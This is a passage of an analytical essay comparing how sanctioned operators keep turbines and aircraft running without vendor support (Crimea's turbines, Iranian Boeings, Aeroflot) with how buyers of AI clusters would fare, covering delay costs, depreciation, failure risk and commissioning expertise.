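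Delay harms the owner of an AI cluster far more than the owner of a power plant. A large gas turbine may run for 30 years, so starting 15 months late loses about 4% of its life. If a cluster stays competitive for five years, the same delay loses 25%, and the lost months are the first ones, when the chips are most valuable. Crimea's turbines produced as much electricity in 2019 as they would have in 2018, but a cluster that starts a year late is already a generation behind.

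Slow decline matters less with AI chips for the same reason. The turbine blades in Crimea were due for replacement after three to four years, and an airliner's deepest inspection comes after six at the earliest. Someone who bought H100s in 2023 would want to replace them by then anyway. Iran has patched up old Boeings for decades, but a 20-year-old chip would be useless for training a leading model, however well maintained.

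GPU failures are also much less dangerous than failures in aircraft or power plants. An airline that flies a jet with a doubtful engine risks the lives of everyone aboard, and Azur Air stopped flying most of its fleet because a regulator would not clear the aircraft. When equipment at the Balaklava power plant shut down in 2024, part of Crimea lost power. AI clusters are not grounded by safety inspectors, and if a GPU breaks, software can drop its server and restart the job, so the owner loses only some computing time.

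Clusters are also easier to strip for parts than aircraft. Aeroflot had to find aircraft of the right type, take them apart and fit the pieces to planes that carry passengers, whereas a technician can move a working GPU between identical servers without certifying anything.

Compared with Russia's turbine operators, a buyer of AI hardware without vendor support is at the greatest disadvantage during start-up. Russia could recruit from people who had watched 18 earlier launches of the same turbine, which had been on the market for decades. In the first months after NVIDIA releases a new rack, almost everyone who has commissioned one works for NVIDIA, its partners or a handful of large customers. Many more people have that experience a year later, but by then the rack is no longer the newest.
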